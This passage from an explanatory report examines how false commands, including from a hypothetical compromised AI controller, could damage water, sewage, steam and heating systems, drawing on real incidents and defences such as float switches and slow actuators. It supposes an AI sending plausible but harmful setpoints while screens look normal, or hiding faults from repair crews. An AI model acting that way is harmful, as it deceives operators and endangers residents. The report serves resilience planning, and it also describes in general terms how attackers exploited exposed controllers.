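| Sewage pump | Stop | Sewage in streets, basements or rivers | Separate float switch that starts a pump, spare space underground |
| Storm pump | Stop | Flooded underpasses and low-lying streets | Separate float switch, backup pump with its own power |
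| Gate or dam valve | Open or close at the wrong time | Flooding downstream or upstream | Limited size of opening, fixed spillway, local lock |

### Stored water and lost pressure

The time available to correct a wrong command can range from minutes to more than a day. Suppose a town uses 40 cubic metres of water an hour and has 1,000 cubic metres in its tower. If the supply pump stops, the tower can supply the town for 25 hours. A sewage pumping station allows far less time. If its pumps stop when its underground chamber has 10 cubic metres to spare and sewage is arriving at 20 litres a second, the chamber fills in just over eight minutes. In a storm that brings five times the flow, it fills in less than two minutes.

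Where a town has no water tower, or the tower runs dry, the pressure in the pipes falls. Pressure normally pushes water out through small leaks, but when it drops too far, the flow can reverse. According to the FBI and EPA notice *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), untreated groundwater could then seep into the pipes. One-way valves can stop dirty water from flowing back through a building's plumbing, but they can't keep groundwater out of a cracked main. After a serious loss of pressure, utilities therefore tell people to boil their water until tests show that it is safe.

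A pump that keeps running usually causes less trouble, because a tank's overflow pipe releases the excess water before the level rises dangerously. The result is a wet field and wasted drinking water. In January 2024 hackers interfered with the controls of water tanks in Muleshoe and Abernathy, two towns in Texas. The Muleshoe tank overflowed for about 30 to 45 minutes, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. The US Treasury put the loss at tens of thousands of gallons when discussing the attacks of the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, two of whose members it sanctioned. OODA Loop's *The Water Sector Is Being Threatened. That Should Worry Everyone* (2024) reports that attackers also made a pump run continuously at one of six Israeli water systems they targeted in April 2020.

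### The disputed case in Oldsmar

A wrong chemical dose could also contaminate the water, and AI already controls dosing at Hwaseong. The most famous example may not have been an attack. In February 2021 the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that an intruder had raised the lye setpoint at Oldsmar's treatment plant to more than a hundred times its normal value. An operator saw the change on the screen and reversed it. The sheriff said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and that other checks would have caught the problem first.

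In 2023 the FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted cyber intrusion had started the Oldsmar incident. The city's former manager called it a "non-event" and suggested that an employee had made a mistake. The incident is therefore weak evidence about hackers, but still a useful example of a wrong setpoint. The operator noticed because the value was absurd. A smaller change would have been harder to spot, leaving the plant more dependent on its other protections, such as a separate sensor that raises an alarm or a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount.

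### Why valves close slowly

A wrong command can also damage pipes. Chris Hughes, who runs water and sewage systems in Cavendish, Vermont, said that talking to security experts had made him think about hackers bursting a pipe by changing the pressure (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Engineers worried about this long before computers, because a careless worker with a hand-operated valve can also burst a pipe this way.

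Water in a long pipe is heavy and hard to compress. When a valve shuts quickly, the water next to it stops while the water further back keeps moving and presses against it. This sends a wave of high pressure back along the pipe, which engineers call pressure surge or water hammer. (Steam mains have their own version, which involves condensed steam.) For a sudden stop, the estimate is:

pressure rise = density × wave speed × change in velocity

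Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and a pressure wave travels through it at roughly 1,000 metres a second in many metal pipes. Suddenly stopping water that was moving at 1 metre a second raises the pressure by 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar. A main that normally runs at 5 bar would briefly have to withstand 15 bar.

A stop counts as sudden if the valve closes before the pressure wave can travel to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes two seconds in a 1,000-metre pipe. If the valve closes more slowly, the returning wave relieves some of the pressure, and the estimated rise falls in proportion. A 20-second closure takes ten times as long as the round trip, so the estimated rise is about 1 bar instead of 10.

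| Time the valve takes to close | Estimated rise in a 1,000-metre pipe | Estimated rise in a 5,000-metre pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 10 bar | 10 bar |
| 10 seconds | 2 bar | 10 bar |
| 20 seconds | 1 bar | 5 bar |
| 60 seconds | 0.3 bar | 1.7 bar |

A closing time that is safe in one pipe may therefore be too short in another. The estimate also assumes that the flow slows evenly. Many valves barely reduce the flow until they are nearly shut, so most of the change comes in the last few seconds and the real surge can be larger. Engineers who design an important main use a more detailed model.

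The best protection against a false command to close a valve is an actuator that can't move quickly. A motor with suitable gears may need a minute to shut a large valve, and no command from the control room can speed it up. A closing time stored in software gives weaker protection because it can be changed.

Other devices limit the surge after it has started. A surge tank, a chamber connected to the pipe, takes in water when the pressure rises and returns it when the pressure falls. A relief valve opens at a chosen pressure and lets some water escape. The simplest relief valves use a spring, so they respond directly to the pressure in the pipe, not to a computer's reading of it. They can still fail if nobody maintains them.

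When a pump stops suddenly, the pressure beyond it drops, then rises as the pressure wave returns. A power cut has the same effect, so designers have to allow for it, for example by adding a heavy flywheel that slows the pump gradually. A false command to stop should therefore be no worse for a well-designed main than a power cut. But a faulty controller may repeat its command, whereas a power cut usually happens once, so a local timer that delays each restart is also useful.

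### Sewage in Maroochy Shire

The best-documented sabotage of a city's sewers was in Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, between February and April 2000. Vitek Boden had worked for the company that installed the radio-linked controls at the council's sewage pumping stations. After the council refused him a job, he used his knowledge of the equipment to interfere with it. Pumps failed to run when needed, and alarms didn't reach the central computer. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

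In a 2008 case study, Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss count at least 46 occasions on which Boden interfered. The system was new, so installation faults were an obvious possible cause, and it took weeks to establish that a person was responsible. The court sentenced Boden to two years in prison, and the Queensland Court of Appeal upheld the sentence in 2002.

A compromised AI would be more like Boden than an outsider, because it would already have information about how the pumps normally behave and permission to send them commands. A float switch wired directly to a standby pump could have reduced the spills, since it starts the pump when the sewage reaches a certain height, without waiting for a command. The switch can't help if the pump is broken or too small for the flow. Some sewers also have an emergency overflow, which protects basements but pollutes the river that receives the sewage.

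### Gates and small dams

Pumps usually have an obvious safe state, but gates may not. A tidal gate has to close when the sea is high and open afterwards to let rainwater drain out of the city. Streets behind it can flood if it shuts during heavy rain and never reopens, and the sea comes in if it stays open at high tide. Some gates avoid this problem because they are hinged, and the water pushes them open or shut without a motor.

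A false command to open a dam valve can release only as much water as the valve can pass. On 7 April 2025 hackers opened the valve that maintains a minimum flow in the river below the Risevatnet dam in Bremanger, western Norway, and it stayed open for about four hours. Norwegian press reports put the extra flow at 497 litres a second, or about 7.2 million litres in total. The riverbed could reportedly handle about 20,000 litres a second, around 40 times the extra flow, and nobody was hurt. In August 2025 Beate Gangås, the head of Norway's Police Security Service, publicly attributed the incident to pro-Russian hackers.

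An intruder who controls a larger valve or gate could do more. In 2013 an Iranian hacker gained access to the control system of the Bowman Dam, a small dam in New York State. According to OODA Loop, this access would have let him operate the sluice gate, but the US Department of Justice says he couldn't move it because workers had disconnected it for maintenance. An operator could get the same protection from a local switch that blocks remote commands except when the gate needs to move.

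Illinois officials investigated an apparent cyberattack on the Algonquin Dam, on the Fox River, but gave no details of what the attacker did. Staff blocked the unauthorised access and kept the dam running, according to CBS News' *Illinois officials investigating "apparent cyberattack" on Monday at Algonquin Dam*.

### The attacks of July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted the controls of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, an operator arrived on Monday morning and found the treatment plant's pump stopped. McLaughlin reports that the city asked residents to save water and supplied them from a local tank while workers spent a couple of hours taking manual control of the pump. According to a city statement quoted in Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S.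 water utilities*, the attackers had shut down the operating controls but had not damaged the plant or affected water quality.

Plymouth, also in Minnesota, found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations, which pump sewage uphill. Staff disconnected the PLCs from the mobile network and ran the equipment manually, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept their services running. Maple Plain did declare a local state of emergency to support its response, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026).

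The most serious publicly described case was in Clayton County, Georgia, where a pump station failed at around 1 a.m. on 27 July, leaving some customers with low pressure or no water. Crews restored pressure by about 4 a.m., and the water authority told people to boil their water until tests the next day showed it was safe. According to Williams (2026), in *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*, the authority later said that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to" the failure. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) omits that uncertainty and says that attackers locked out the operators and shut down the station.

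On 30 July the FBI and EPA announced that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. The attackers had reached PLCs over the internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, so the utilities could no longer monitor the equipment and sometimes couldn't control it. Some utilities reported lost pressure, and some reported flooding. The notice doesn't give the location or severity of the flooding. CISA (2026) added in an alert the same day that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

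In August, CISA said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) adds that the activity affected at least 12 states and that CISA knew of no significant disruption.

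The count of 100 is of targets, so it doesn't show how many towns lost water or how many pumps stopped. Minnesota's IT agency confirmed that the attacks had affected more than 30 systems in the state but was still working out how many had their operations disrupted. A map by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, relies on public reporting and gives a smaller total. The state figures in Small Wars Journal's summary add up to 55 incidents in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. CSIS rated the damage in Georgia as medium and everything else as lower.

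Lee of Dragos told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall another time when attackers had affected operations at so many targets at once. He and CISA could both be right, because the campaign was unusually wide but did little harm at most sites.

### Why the effects differed

According to the FBI and EPA, one reason some utilities suffered more than others is that their PLCs did different jobs. A utility whose PLC only monitored a tank lost its readings while the pumps kept running, but if the PLC controlled a pump, the pump could stop. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one city whose affected PLCs tracked water levels, pressure, pump operation and alarms. When those readings are lost, someone has to visit each site, but there is time to do so.

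The effects also depended on the PLC model, what the connected equipment did, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Storage probably mattered too. ASIS International describes a plant that staff restarted from a backup within 90 minutes, while a tower that usually holds two days' supply kept the taps running. Clayton County's customers lost pressure almost as soon as the pump station failed.

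CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* credits manual overrides and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding and contamination. Those measures clearly helped in Braham, but the claim about flooding is too strong, since the FBI and EPA had already reported some flooding. The claim about contamination has better support. According to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* (2026), officials had found no evidence that the attacks made drinking water unsafe.

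Shared suppliers helped the attack spread. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which could let an attacker reuse a successful method on other customers. CISA warned that even well-protected utilities should check for mobile modems that suppliers had installed without documenting them.

There appears to be no public evidence that any utility's AI controller was involved in the July attacks. They therefore show more about how water systems cope when operators lose control than about what a compromised AI would do. Most of the July victims soon noticed a problem because they could no longer log in or see their equipment. A compromised AI could leave the screens working while sending plausible but harmful setpoints. Stored water helps in either case, but only if someone notices the problem before the tank is empty.

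Many utilities remained exposed after the attacks. The security firm Securin found 791 PLCs of one targeted model still reachable over the internet on 17 November, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. Some may have belonged to factories or other businesses.

### Who carried out the July attacks

Iran is the main suspect, but by late August the US government had not formally attributed the attacks. Intelligence officials thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota incidents, although their agencies had not concluded this definitively, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). However, according to a photo caption in the same newspaper's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026), the agencies blame Iran's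 Revolutionary Guard. President Trump dismissed the idea that Iran was responsible and blamed Minnesota's government, while Governor Tim Walz blamed Iran.

The circumstantial case for Iranian involvement is fairly good. The United States had been at war with Iran since February, and US agencies had already accused Iranian-affiliated hackers of attacking PLCs at American water utilities. CSIS writes that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility. McLaughlin reported on 12 August that the group had not done so, so the claim may have come later. The claim proves little, because the group has made false claims before. Minnesota's IT agency found similarities in timing and method but couldn't tell whether one actor was behind all the incidents. Attacking equipment with weak passwords also takes so little skill that the method isn't clear evidence of a government's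 involvement.

Some articles confuse the July attacks with an earlier campaign that US agencies have attributed to Iranian-affiliated hackers. For example, Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, writes that the July attackers disabled alarms and shutdowns. That finding comes from *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which the FBI, CISA and other agencies last updated on 22 July, before the Minnesota attacks began. The FBI and EPA report altered control programs at one or more organisations in the July attacks, but don't describe what the changes did.

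The earlier campaign is closer to what a compromised AI could do if it were allowed to rewrite control logic. At one site, the attackers kept the part of the PLC's program that ran the equipment but added instructions that overrode the equipment's safe operating limits. The agencies also found changes that let equipment enter an unsafe condition without warning the operators. A float switch wired directly to a pump's motor would still stop the pump, because the switch doesn't depend on the program.

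## What false commands can do to steam and district heating

Most heating networks carry hot water, and a few carry steam. A false command to a hot-water network will usually make it deliver too little heat, and the buildings take hours to cool. A steam main can burst suddenly if water collects inside it, but a false command alone is unlikely to cause that.

### How steam differs from hot water

In a hot-water network, pumps push water around a closed loop. The water might leave the plant at 90°C, heat the buildings and return at 50°C. Steam needs no pumps because boiler pressure drives it along the main. It releases most of its heat when it condenses in the buildings.

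A kilogram of steam at the pressure used in Manhattan releases about 2,000 kilojoules when it condenses, while a kilogram of water cooling from 90°C to 50°C releases about 170 (4.2 × 40). Steam therefore carries about 12 times as much heat per kilogram, but the main has to hold it at high pressure.

Con Edison, the utility that runs Manhattan's steam system, can send out 8.5 million pounds (about 3,900 tonnes) of steam an hour. According to Con Edison (2022), it serves more than 1,500 customers south of 96th Street, some of which use the steam for air conditioning or to protect works of art. Losing steam would cause problems in summer too.

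Operators of a hot-water network can usually change the supply temperature, the pump speeds and the output of the boilers from a control room. Some can also command the heat controllers in individual buildings. Operators of a steam system control the boilers and therefore the pressure in the main. It is less clear how many valves under the streets they can move remotely. Con Edison's job advertisement *Engineer* suggests that at least some of these valves have motors.

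Several protections work without the control room. Boilers and some water mains have spring-loaded relief valves, and another device cuts off a boiler's fuel if its water level drops too low. On a large boiler, a separate control system may cut off the fuel, and it protects the boiler only if the AI can't change it. Buildings on Con Edison's steam system also have their own shut-off valves and pressure-reducing equipment, according to Con Edison's *Steam FAQs*.

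Steam systems need traps, which are automatic valves that let water out and keep steam in. A trap that sticks open wastes steam. Con Edison's *Maintenance Services* estimates that a hole an eighth of an inch wide loses about 52,000 pounds of steam a month, worth roughly $1,500 in winter. A trap that sticks shut is more dangerous, because water collects in the pipe. Purely mechanical traps take no commands, so a compromised AI can't close them and the control room can't open one that is blocked.

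### How water can burst a steam main

Some steam always condenses on the way to customers, and the water gathers at low points in the main. If the steam traps don't drain it, fast-moving steam can raise waves in it until one fills the pipe. The steam then drives this slug of water along the main until it hits a bend or a closed valve.

A trapped bubble of steam can do similar damage. At Manhattan's operating pressure, steam takes up about 150 times as much space as the same weight of water. If cooler water surrounds the bubble, the steam condenses almost at once and leaves a nearly empty space. Water rushes in from both sides and collides, causing a pressure surge like the one from a valve that shuts too fast. A relief valve gives little protection because the surge can be over before it opens.

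### The Manhattan explosion of 2007

A 20-inch steam main burst under Lexington Avenue and East 41st Street at 5:56 p.m. on 18 July 2007. It was an accident, not a cyberattack. One woman died of a heart attack while running away, according to Claims Journal (2008). ENR's *Manhattan Pipe Burst Report Spurs Changes* reports that the burst severely burned two other people and shot boiling water nearly 400 feet into the air. It left a hole about 10 metres across and more than 5 metres deep, according to Sinha, Vecchio and colleagues in *Condensation Induced Waterhammer in District Steam Distribution Systems*.

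Con Edison's *Steam Report* (2007) summarises the findings of two engineering firms the company commissioned to investigate. Heavy rain that morning had surrounded the buried main with water, which cooled it and made more steam condense inside. Two traps should have drained the condensate, but a contractor had sealed a leaking joint with epoxy months earlier, and some of the epoxy had apparently got into the traps.

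Just before the explosion, a routine adjustment elsewhere on the system changed the flow of steam. Some steam entered the cooled water and formed a bubble, which collapsed. The pressure probably exceeded 1,200 pounds per square inch (83 bar), more than seven times its normal level. By the rough estimate used for water pipes, stopping water moving at about 7 metres a second would produce a surge of that size. The pipe dated from 1924, but the engineers found it in good condition and concluded that its age had not contributed.

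A security camera recorded vapour, a warning sign, at the site from about 9 a.m. until 10:10 a.m. When a safety patrol arrived at around 11:30, more than six hours before the explosion, the vapour had gone, so the crew decided that nothing needed doing. The vapour had stopped because there was enough water around the main to cool it, so its absence was also a sign of danger.

Con Edison had an interest in the investigation's outcome. New York's regulators were harsher, saying the company should have known about the unsafe conditions, according to Law360's *Regulators Blame Con Ed For Steam Pipe Explosion*. In a 2008 settlement, Con Edison agreed not to recover about $37 million in costs from its customers. Con Edison's *Steam Case Settlement Approved by Public Service Commission* (2008) lists the changes it made, including replacing all 1,654 traps, inspecting manholes in flood-prone areas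 during heavy rain, overseeing repairs more closely and adding remote monitoring.

A compromised AI that controlled the steam flow could make an adjustment like the one that set off the explosion, but that adjustment would probably have been harmless if the main had been properly drained. An attacker can't use software commands to cause rain or put epoxy in a steam trap. Good drainage and maintenance therefore protect a steam main from the effects of both false and ordinary commands.

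### The missing evidence on AI and steam

There is little public evidence about whether AI controls any city's steam mains. The Copenhagen and Helsinki projects involve hot water rather than steam. Con Edison's *Steam* describes a remote monitoring system that alerts dispatchers to conditions that need attention. The system covered 124 locations, with another 100 planned for 2025. *Steam* also describes a model that estimates the likelihood and consequences of failures to help staff plan maintenance. It mentions no AI that commands valves or boilers, but Con Edison could still have one, and the page doesn't cover other steam companies.

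AI could be dangerous even if it only gave advice. Software that learned to treat vapour as the sign of trouble might repeat the patrol's mistake at every monitored site. A compromised version could hide a flooded manhole or move a faulty trap down the repair list. Con Edison still has trained staff inspect the system by eye every week, which gives it a check on its monitoring.

### Lviv, January 2024

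Attackers have cut off a city's heat at least once, in Lviv in western Ukraine. They disrupted a district heating company there from late on 22 January 2024 into the next day, according to Security Affairs' *FrostyGoop ICS malware targets Ukraine*. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, says the attackers sent unauthorised commands to heating controllers. The system malfunctioned and its measurements became inaccurate, so operators couldn't rely on them to tell how much heat was reaching customers.

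Dragos reports that the company supplied over 600 apartment buildings at the time, and that fixing the problem took almost two days while temperatures were below freezing. Ukraine's security service gave a milder account to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. It spoke of "more than 600 households" and said the company had quickly restored heating and hot water.

The two figures probably have the same origin, because Dragos got its information from a centre that belongs to the security service. The difference may come from translation, since the Ukrainian word *budynok* can mean a house or an apartment block. Apartment buildings seem more likely, because local media placed the disruption in Sykhiv, a district of about 100,000 people, where 600 households would be a very small part of the population. "Quickly" and "almost two days" are harder to reconcile. Ukraine had a reason to play down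 the damage during a war, while Dragos sells protection against such attacks.

The attackers had first gained access in April 2023, nine months earlier. They may have waited for winter, but the public accounts don't establish this.

None of these accounts mentions an AI controller, though one that relied on the same inaccurate measurements could also have sent out the wrong amount of heat.

### Poland, December 2025

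The attacks in Poland were more ambitious but did less harm to customers. They took place on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. Two of the targets were combined heat and power plants, which produce electricity and heat from the same fuel. CERT Polska, the national cyber incident response team, described the larger plant in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) and the smaller one about six months later in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

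| Target | Apparent aim | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Destroy control and communication equipment | Grid operators lost contact and remote control, but the farms kept generating |
| Larger plant, heating almost 500,000 customers | Destroy data and interrupt the heat supply | Security software halted the main attack, and the heat stayed on |
| Smaller plant, heating about 50,000 residents | Disrupt the plant's equipment | A steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped for a short time, but customers kept their heat and electricity |

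At the larger plant, data-destroying software had started on more than 100 machines when the plant's security software stopped it. A second attempt that day also failed. CERT Polska had found signs of an intruder dating back to March, including an interest in industrial control systems. It is unclear how close the plant's customers came to losing their heating. Even a successful attack might not have turned it off, because the software targeted data, and boilers and pumps can often keep running on their local controllers when other computers fail.

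The attackers got further at the smaller plant. At about 7 a.m. they stopped several PLCs and locked the staff out of them, which shut down the turbine and the plant's water treatment equipment. Staff began restoring the controllers from backups at about 7:30. CERT Polska credits their quick response with keeping the outage short. It may also have helped that many such plants can send steam around a stopped turbine and keep supplying heat. A longer loss of treated water could eventually have forced the boilers to stop.

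Maintenance was under way at the smaller plant, so its managers first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. They reported the shutdown to CERT Polska for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks. By then the staff had started repairs, but the attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. Reloading the controllers also erased records useful to investigators. Managers could easily make the same misdiagnosis if an AI controller sent a wrong command on a maintenance day.

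CERT Polska describes no AI controller at any of these sites, but it thinks a language model probably wrote part of the destructive script used against a manufacturing company the same day. That code was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, although it was slower than overwriting the whole file.

The attackers' identity is disputed. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely matched that of a group often called Berserk Bear, but Lee of Dragos attributes the attack on the renewable sites to ELECTRUM.

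### A burst main or a cold home

A burst steam main can kill or burn people nearby before anyone has time to react, but the physical damage is mostly local. A loss of heat can affect a whole district, but it does so gradually. A simple estimate of how a building cools is:

indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + starting difference × e^(−hours without heat ÷ time constant)

The time constant is the number of hours the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting value. It is longer in heavy, well-insulated buildings. The figures in the table are for rooms that start at 20°C, with −5°C outside and nothing else warming the building.

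| Hours without heat | Time constant of 50 hours | Time constant of 150 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17°C | 19°C |
| 12 | 15°C | 18°C |
| 24 | 10°C | 16°C |
| 48 | 5°C | 13°C |

Residents might therefore not notice an outage like the one at the smaller Polish plant, even if it did interrupt the heat. Two days without heat would be dangerous for babies and frail older people in a badly insulated building. In a longer outage, water could freeze in pipes and radiators and burst them.

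Public evidence shows that attackers have achieved only one of these harms, loss of heat, most clearly in Lviv. In Poland, attackers stopped equipment but did not cut off customers' heat. There appears to be no publicly known case of a cyberattack bursting a city's steam main.

An attack that only turned off the steam could still lead to a pressure accident if staff rushed to turn it back on. Water collects in pipes as they cool, and in *Tips for Steam Maintenance, Operation & Conservation*, Con Edison tells customers to drain their lines before the steam returns. Restoring a steam network safely can therefore take much longer than correcting the false command.

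## How failures spread between city systems

City services depend on one another, so a false command to one can harm several. If a water pump stops, for example, the control room needs a working phone line to send a repair crew, and the crew needs a clear road to reach the pump.

### Four kinds of dependency

Engineers often sort the dependencies between systems into four categories, which Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) set out in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*.

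- Physical: one service needs something that another supplies. A water pump needs electricity, and a heating plant needs treated water.
- Cyber: one service needs information that another carries. A control room can't see a remote pumping station if the mobile network between them fails.
- Geographic: one local event can damage several services. A burst water main can flood the phone cables under the same street.
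- Logical: the services affect each other in some other way, often through people's decisions. When home internet fails, people switch to their phones and overload the mobile network.

According to the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), most analyses focus on physical and cyber dependencies and pay less attention to geographic ones. Logical dependencies are probably the easiest to miss because they don't appear on any map of pipes or cables.

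Dependencies can also form a loop. In the standard example, given in *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017), a power grid's control systems need communications to receive commands, while routers and phone masts need power from the grid.

### Why a loop can collapse suddenly

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of such a loop. The model has two networks of equal size, for example power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station is paired with one computer, and each depends on the other. A power station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main surviving part of its own network.

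If some power stations fail, their partner computers fail too, which cuts other computers off from the main computer network. Those computers then fail and take down their own power stations, and this repeats until there are no further failures.

If the links within each network are random, the share of nodes (stations or computers) that must survive the first failure is:

one network alone: 1 ÷ k

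two dependent networks: 2.4554 ÷ k

If nodes have an average of four links each (k = 4), a single network keeps a connected core until 75% of its nodes have failed. The dependent pair collapses after an initial failure of about 39% of nodes (1 − 2.4554 ÷ 4). The single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing, but in the pair about 31% of the nodes still work just before the threshold and almost none just after it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, describes this abrupt collapse as the sign of the pair's vulnerability.

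A few highly connected nodes normally protect a single network against random failures. In the model, they make two interdependent networks more vulnerable, because a highly connected node in one may rely on a node with hardly any links in the other. A city would have a similar problem if its largest water plant depended on one isolated phone mast.

The 39% threshold is almost useless for estimating a city's own risk. Real networks aren't random, and their parts rarely depend on exactly one counterpart. The model has no batteries, repairs or passage of time, so a computer fails as soon as its power station does. It also counts every isolated node as failed, but a signal controller that loses contact with the traffic centre can keep timing the lights at its own junction.

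Electrical failures also spread differently from those in the model. In many network models, a failure passes to neighbouring components, but when a power line fails, its current moves to parallel lines and may overload one of them. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) argues that including this physics can change a study's conclusions, and that more connections between networks can reduce the risk of cascading failure because better communications can help operators stop it. *Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks* (2015) adds different types of equipment and more complicated conditions for failure. The simpler model is still useful as a warning that a loop of dependencies can turn a gradual decline into a sudden one.

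### Cascades and common causes

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, a power cut turns off the traffic signals, the resulting congestion delays a fuel delivery, and a pump stops when its generator runs out of fuel. In a common-cause failure, several services fail because they share a faulty or hostile component. For example, one supplier's corrupted update could stop a town's pumps and mistime its traffic signals on the same morning, without either failure causing the other.

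The right repair depends on whether one failure caused the next or they all had a common cause. If a power failure started a cascade, restoring the power early prevents the later failures. But if a compromised AI controls both the traffic signals and the water pumps, correcting the signals won't restart the pumps. A common cause can also affect places that aren't connected to each other. The July 2026 attacks affected more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. There is no public sign that one town's failure caused another's, but many of the victims had exposed equipment.

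### How reserves buy time

Batteries, fuel and stored water determine how far a cascade spreads. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how blackouts affect data centres, treats a site as offline only if the power cut outlasts its backup. Under this rule, extending the backup from 12 to 48 hours makes a difference only in power cuts that last between 12 and 48 hours.

The same rule applies to an imaginary town that loses power at noon for more than a day. Phone masts in Portugal have batteries that last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, so the town's masts are given six hours of battery. The other reserves in the table are illustrative assumptions. The last column shows what happens if the power stays on but a compromised AI sends false commands to the signals and the pump at noon.

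| Service | Reserve | After a power cut at noon | After false commands at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | 4 hours of battery | Dark at 4 p.m. | Wrong timings from noon |
| Phones and data links | 6 hours of battery | Fail at 6 p.m. | Keep working |
| Water pump | 12 hours of generator fuel | Stops at midnight | Stops at noon |
| Tap water | 10 hours of water in a tower | Runs out at 10 a.m. the next day | Runs out at 10 p.m. |

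After the power cut, the town has 22 hours before the taps run dry, and one fuel delivery before midnight would extend that. The delivery gets harder from 4 p.m., when the lorry has to cross junctions with dark signals, and harder still from 6 p.m., when the pumping station can't report that its fuel is low.

The false commands leave only ten hours. The signal batteries and the generator don't help because they are backups for a power outage, and the town still has power. The water in the tower does help because gravity delivers it without a command. But if the AI had let the tower fall to a fifth of its usual level overnight, the taps would run dry at 2 p.m.

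The phones still work in this case, and a worker who reaches the pump may be able to start it by hand. But staff first have to notice the problem and then drive there through streets where traffic backed up from a junction with mistimed signals may already be blocking the next junction.

The example assumes that one AI controls both signals and pumps, but none of the named deployments works that way. An attacker could cause the same result with two separate AIs by compromising a supplier they share.

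### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Three recent power cuts show how failures spread, although none is evidence of sabotage by an AI. The largest left mainland Spain and Portugal without electricity on 28 April 2025. The Government of Spain (2025) found no evidence that a cyberattack caused it.

*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of faults, mostly in how the Spanish grid controlled its voltage. At 12:32:57, generators in Granada disconnected and the voltage rose. The rise caused more generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage again. Within 24 seconds of the loss in Granada, the power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

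An automatic defence cut off some customers but couldn't stop the collapse. It works when a grid has too little power, whereas this grid had too much voltage. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to push voltage higher. Spain also had equipment that could lower the voltage, but operators had to connect it manually. About 58% of its capacity was in use at 12:32, and they didn't have time to connect the rest.

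The cascade was much slower outside the grid, because other services had reserves. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from phones to measure the share of people in Portugal who had no mobile service at all. That share rose from below 0.1% to over 10% within two hours, and to more than a third that evening as batteries and generators ran out.

| Portuguese mobile network | Customers without service at the peak |
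|---|---|
| MEO | Just over 16% |
| NOS | Nearly 30% |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% |
| DIGI | More than 90% |

All four networks lost the same electricity supply. Kehoe attributes the differences between them mainly to their batteries and generators, though DIGI's central equipment may have failed too. Having several networks also helped with emergency calls. The regulator reported in Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) that the emergency number was hard to reach from landlines but worked wherever at least one mobile network survived.

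Some of the imaginary town's problems have happened in real life. Associação Portuguesa da Energia's *Resilience of Energy Consumption in Portugal*, a summary of a seminar with utilities and regulators, describes how traffic jams and the lack of power hampered fuel deliveries to generators. People also relied more on their phones because their home internet had stopped. Services with their own generators did better. FM radio had no apparent failures, according to INESC TEC.

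Keeping the power on at one site wasn't always enough to maintain normal internet traffic. *SPARC* notes that eight operators kept their data centres in Spain and Portugal running, yet traffic at four major internet exchanges still fell by between 33% and 70%. Many of the data centres' users presumably had no power or connection.

The blackout stopped near the French border. It very briefly disrupted a small part of south-west France but did not significantly disturb the rest of Europe's grid, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Disconnecting the cross-border lines protected France, but Spain soon needed them again. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, used power from France to restart its first substation at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. It had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m. the next day. Power returned in Portugal after nearly 10 hours according to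 INESC TEC, or 12 according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

### San Francisco, December 2025

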